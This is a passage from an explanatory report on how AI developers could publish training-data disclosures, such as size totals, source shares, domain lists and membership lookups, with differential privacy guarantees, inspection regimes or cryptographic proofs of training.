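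Yet the post probably already reveals the author's illness, so learning that it was in the training data may do little further harm. The danger is greater with private data, such as a clinic's messages, but the template lets developers describe such datasets without naming them unless they are publicly known. Privacy is therefore a weak reason for OpenAI and Google to replace the list of large public websites with broad categories.

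## Applying the formal guarantees to each item of a disclosure

To name the large websites in its training data without exposing small ones, a developer could add noise to each site's page count and leave out sites with low counts. Such a list can have a formal guarantee, but other parts of a disclosure cannot, because their purpose is to show particular records.

| Item | Can differential privacy apply? | What it would protect | Cost in accuracy |
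|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | Yes, with noise | Whether one record counted towards the total | Negligible for a large corpus |
| Shares by source | Yes, with noise and fixed categories | One record's presence and category | Negligible for large sources, serious for tiny ones |
| Dataset names | Only if no single record affects them | Nothing beyond what the names already imply | None |
| Domain list | Yes, with noise and a minimum count | People on small sites | Small sites disappear |
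| Loss curves | Yes, if the model is private | One record's effect on the curve | Small |
| Checkpoints | Only through private training | Each training sequence | Large, as VaultGemma shows |
| Explanations | Yes, unless they show training records | Each training sequence | None beyond private training if they use only the model |
| Membership lookup | Only with deliberate wrong answers | The record in question | 27% of answers are wrong at an epsilon of 1 |
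| Full corpus | No, only a synthetic substitute | The real records | The substitute cannot show what the real corpus contained |

### Totals and shares

An exact total can reveal the last record to someone who knows all the others. Kamath and Ullman avoid this problem by treating the size of the dataset as public. A developer can instead add Laplace noise, a continuous version of the noise that the clinic added to its patient count. At an epsilon of 1, the chance that this noise changes a count by more than 7 is less than one in a thousand. A change of 7 is negligible in a total of a billion documents.

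Token counts need more noise because one document can contain many tokens. If the developer counts at most 100,000 tokens per document, the typical noise is about 100,000 tokens, which is one hundred-millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus. The developer can then convert the noisy total into one of the EU's size bands without weakening the privacy guarantee.

To publish the share of records from each source, the developer adds noise to the count in each category and calculates the shares from the noisy counts. If every record belongs to exactly one category, one record changes only one count, so a single epsilon covers the whole table. If a person can appear in several categories, the noise must grow in proportion to the number of categories, as in *Urania* (2025), which describes private summaries of how people use AI. The noise matters most for small sources. For example, a count of 20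 patients from one clinic would be off by more than 3 about 5% of the time.

### Why an exact list of names has no guarantee

Suppose a developer lists every website that supplied at least one page. If a site supplied only one page, its name appears with probability 1 when that page is in the data and 0 when it is not. As with explanations that show training records, only delta can allow for this difference, however large epsilon is. Here delta would have to be 1, which gives no protection.

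The same rule fails for Wikipedia, although naming Wikipedia harms nobody. The definition covers every possible dataset, including one that contains a single Wikipedia page, so the rule fails even though the real dataset contains millions of them.

Some dataset names in a disclosure do not depend on individual records. If a developer decided to use Common Crawl before looking at any of its pages, adding or removing one page would not have changed that decision. Publishing the name therefore has an epsilon of zero, but it still raises an attacker's estimate that any given page in the archive was used for training. Differential privacy does not limit this increase because the estimate would rise by the same amount if the developer had left that page out.

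*Qrlew* (2024), which describes software for private database queries, makes the same distinction. Group names that are already public need no protection, but names taken from the data do. *Plume* (2022) gives the example of a list of recipe searches that includes the misspelling "kasagna". If only one person typed it, its appearance on the list reveals that this person's searches are in the data.

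### A private list of domains

*Differentially Private Set Union* (Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard way to publish names taken from data. In the simplest case, where each person has one document, the developer counts the documents from each domain, adds Laplace noise to each count and lists only the domains whose noisy counts exceed a threshold.

The threshold has to hide a domain whose only document came from one person. Its true count is 1, so it appears on the list only if the noise exceeds the threshold minus 1. Laplace noise exceeds a positive number x with probability ½e^(−εx). Setting this probability equal to delta gives:

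threshold = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a billion, the threshold is about 21.

| Documents from the domain | Chance of appearing on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 10 | about 1 in 120,000 |
| 21 | about 49% |
| 30 | more than 99.99% |
| 1 million | effectively 100% |

The developer can also publish the noisy counts of the listed domains without weakening the privacy guarantee. The noise would rarely change a count of one million by more than 7, so it has little effect on large domains, and one-person sites are left off the list.

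Delta matters more here than in DP-SGD, because it is the actual probability of exposing a one-person site. If the corpus contains 100 million such sites, there is about a 10% chance that at least one appears on the list. Reducing delta to one in a trillion cuts that chance to about 0.01% and raises the threshold only to 28.

If one person can have up to 100 documents, the same noise as before gives that person an epsilon of 100, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. To restore an epsilon of 1, the developer has to make the noise 100 times as large. The threshold must then be about 2,100 if all 100 documents are on one domain, or about 2,465 if they are on 100 different domains, because the person has 100 chances of exposure. Either case is possible, so the developer should use the higher figure.

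A domain with a million documents still appears, and its count is rarely wrong by more than 700, or 0.07%. But a forum with 1,000 posts is almost certainly left out, even if 500 different people wrote them.

In a better approach, described by Gopi and colleagues, each person has a total weight of 1 to divide among the domains they used, and the threshold is about 25. If the forum's 500 members posted nowhere else, its weight is 500 and it appears on the list. The published figure would be closer to the number of people involved, though it would no longer be a document count. *DP-SIPS* (Swanberg, Desfontaines and Haney, 2023) recovers more of the rare names by running the selection several times. The first round finds and removes the most popular names using little of the privacy budget, so people can give more weight to the names that remain.

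Some regulations also require a minimum number of people in every published group. *DPSQL+* (2026) describes software that enforces both this rule and differential privacy. All these methods require knowing which documents came from the same person, which is often impossible for web pages.

A guarantee that protects individual people does not hide a publisher with a million pages. If no journalist wrote more than 100 of those pages, the noise conceals the removal of any one journalist's work, which changes the publisher's count by at most 100, but removing the publisher changes the count by a million. To conceal the publisher at an epsilon of 1, the developer would need a threshold of about 21 million documents, which would remove almost every domain from the list. Most publishers would probably prefer to be on the list, since they want to know whether a developer used their work.

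### Loss curves, checkpoints and explanations

A developer may publish a loss curve to show how well training went. If the model has a formal guarantee, a curve of its loss on separate test data reveals nothing more about the training records. A curve of its loss on the training data uses those records again, so it needs its own noise.

This noise can be very small. Suppose the curve has 100 points, each an average over the same million sequences, and the developer caps each sequence's loss at 10. One sequence can then change an average by at most about 0.00001. If the developer gives each point an epsilon of 0.01, the typical noise is 0.001, and the whole curve adds 1 to the model's epsilon.

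The calculation fails for an ordinary model because nobody has bounded how much one record might change the model, and therefore the loss on every other record. For the same reason, a developer cannot give ordinary checkpoints a guarantee by adding a little noise to their parameters after training. The noise has to be added during training, which reduces the model's capability, as VaultGemma shows.

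Explanations computed only from a differentially private model need no additional noise, but those computed from the training data need a share of the privacy budget.

### Noisy lookups and synthetic data

An exact membership lookup fails for the same reason as an exact list of names. A developer could instead answer truthfully with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise give the wrong answer. At an epsilon of 1, the lookup would be right 73% of the time. A "yes" would raise a stranger's estimate that a record was used from 10% to only 23%, but an author checking whether the developer had used a novel would learn just as little. An accuracy of 99% would require an epsilon of 4.6. The developer would also have to give the same answer every time, or the stranger could average out the errors by repeating the question.

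A developer cannot publish the real corpus privately, however much noise it adds, but it could publish synthetic text generated by a procedure with its own privacy guarantee. Researchers are still improving the calculations behind such guarantees, as in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026). Synthetic text might help researchers study common topics or biases, but it cannot show whether a particular article was in the original data.

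### A private summary beside an ordinary model

Almost every developer that publishes a summary has trained its model without differential privacy. Seeman, Reimherr and Slavkovic (2022), in *Formal Privacy for Partially Private Data*, explain that a collection of outputs has a finite total privacy loss only if every informative output is private. A non-private model and a private summary therefore have no joint privacy guarantee, however much noise the summary contains.

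The summary's own guarantee still limits how much an attacker can learn from it. Suppose an attacker already knows every other record, and an attack on the model leaves them 53% sure that the target is a member. A summary with an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta can raise that confidence to at most 75%, while an exact list of domains could raise it to 100%.

For attackers who are unsure about the other records, Seeman and colleagues compare the conclusions an attacker draws from the model and the actual summary with those the attacker would draw if the summary had used a substitute for the target's record. When delta is zero, the probability of any conclusion differs between the two cases by at most e^ε − 1. At an epsilon of 0.1, that is about 10.5 percentage points. At an epsilon of 1, the formula gives more than 100 points, which is no limit at all on a difference in probability.

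These limits hold only if the summary's procedure does not depend on what the developer has already released. For example, if the developer sets the threshold after seeing which names would appear, the choice of threshold may reveal something.

Publishing exact figures beside noisy ones causes a similar difficulty. *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (2020) explains that the US Census Bureau must by law report each state's exact population while protecting its other statistics. Two datasets that differ by one person have different totals, so once the total is public, at most one of them is possible. *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) develops a guarantee for what remains uncertain after the exact figures are public. AI developers can mostly avoid this problem because California accepts ranges and the EU asks for size bands.

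A private list is most useful for people whom the model barely exposes. A personal website that a large model trained on once is probably very hard to detect from the model, but an exact domain list would identify it immediately, which a private list prevents. A private list helps patients much less if a company repeatedly used their notes in fine-tuning, since an attack on the model may already find them.

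### Access for regulators and researchers

Instead of publishing noisy data for everyone, a developer can show exact data to a few people. They might search the corpus on the developer's computers and leave with only their conclusions. According to Shen and colleagues, a US district court allowed a form of this in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, where data owners could inspect training data.

Inspectors need more than a search for exact phrases. Shen and colleagues warn that such a search misses paraphrases and translations, and that a language model can reproduce a text even if its training data contain none of the text's original n-grams. Inspection also requires the developer to trust the inspectors to keep the data secret, and the inspectors to trust that they are looking at the data the developer really used.

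*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check a developer's account of its training data. The developer gives an inspector the data in training order, the code and the saved checkpoints. The inspector reruns a few segments of the training and compares the results with the checkpoints. Because models temporarily memorise what they have recently processed, the inspector also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that the developer says came just before it. These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original training run. But they are heuristics, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to only a few records. A regulator could therefore use them to confirm the broad contents of a corpus, but not to confirm that one patient's notes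 were absent.

The inspector may not need to see the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes giving the inspector only hashes, short codes that change if the underlying data change. A computing cluster runs the checks on the real data, so both sides have to trust the cluster.

### Lookups for people with a claim

A developer could also answer exact lookups only for people with a right to know. A publisher might prove that it controls a website by placing a code on it, and a patient might prove their identity as they would for a request under the GDPR. The developer would then search its corpus and send the answer only to the requester. It would not need to add noise, because the noise would protect the same person who is asking.

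The search itself is feasible. OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens within seconds, though only for exact matches. Shen and colleagues call for compact indexes that make lookups efficient, and for definitions of membership that tolerate small changes to a text. A patient may be especially hard to find if the developer removed their name from the notes.

Checking identity is probably the service's weakest point. Even a perfect identity check would not stop an employer from pressuring a job applicant to request a lookup and show the result. The person asking also has to trust the developer, because an outsider cannot verify a "no" without access to the data. Regulators could test the service with documents they had already found during an inspection.

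### Proofs about training data

Cryptography might reduce the need to trust the developer. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the dataset without revealing it. After training, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the model was trained on that dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) requires that an honest developer can always produce such a proof, that a dishonest developer cannot, and that the proof reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

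*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that a committed model was trained on a committed dataset. Auditors can later request a calculation on the dataset and receive a proof that the answer is correct. In principle, a regulator could use this to verify a noisy domain list, and a patient could use it to get a lookup result that the developer could not falsify.

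The main obstacle is computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training a model is harder to prove than using one, because the proof must also cover gradients, the optimiser's internal state and random sampling. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes per training step for a small image network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps, as many as VaultGemma took, would take almost three years even for the small network. Another system proves that a developer trained with differential privacy, but it takes around 100 hours even on the small CIFAR-10 images. A practical version for language models would let Google prove that it trained VaultGemma with the differential privacy it claims.

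Liang and colleagues need less computation because they prove less. The developer commits to the finished model, an auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text without using the training data. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds, and checking the proof takes less than half a second.

A newspaper that had hidden a random string on its website could use these proven losses to test a model that does not reveal log-probabilities. For ordinary text, though, proving a low loss does not make it better evidence of membership. Each proven loss also gives an attacker information that the developer might otherwise have withheld.

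*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check the training itself with much less computation, but with some loss of mathematical certainty. The software records a hash of every batch of data and a short fingerprint of the model's parameters at each update. It then replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded changes. On a model with 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of updates, the method increased training time by at most 19%.

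Replaying randomly chosen updates is more likely to expose widespread cheating than to expose a single hidden record. If 1% of updates are replayed, there is a 99% chance of missing a single dishonest update, but less than a 1% chance of missing every one of 500. The fast version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and everyone has to trust that the developer cannot alter or imitate it.

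The resulting certificate lets others check whether the developer trained on a particular text. If both the model and its data are open, the certificate can confirm that the text was present or absent. If only the model's parameters are open, it can rule out undeclared texts, such as test questions. If the public has only query access, it can certify neither presence nor absence. If anyone can run these checks, strangers can use them to find out whether a person's record was in the training data, so the certificate suits public text better than patients' messages.

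All these proofs concern exact data. Shen and colleagues point out that changing a few words gives a text a completely different hash, even if its meaning stays the same. The developer can also choose what data to commit to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which covers cases where the verifier never sees the training data, explicitly excludes attacks in which the developer forges the committed dataset. A developer that paraphrased a novel before committing to a dataset could truthfully prove that the dataset did not contain the original text.
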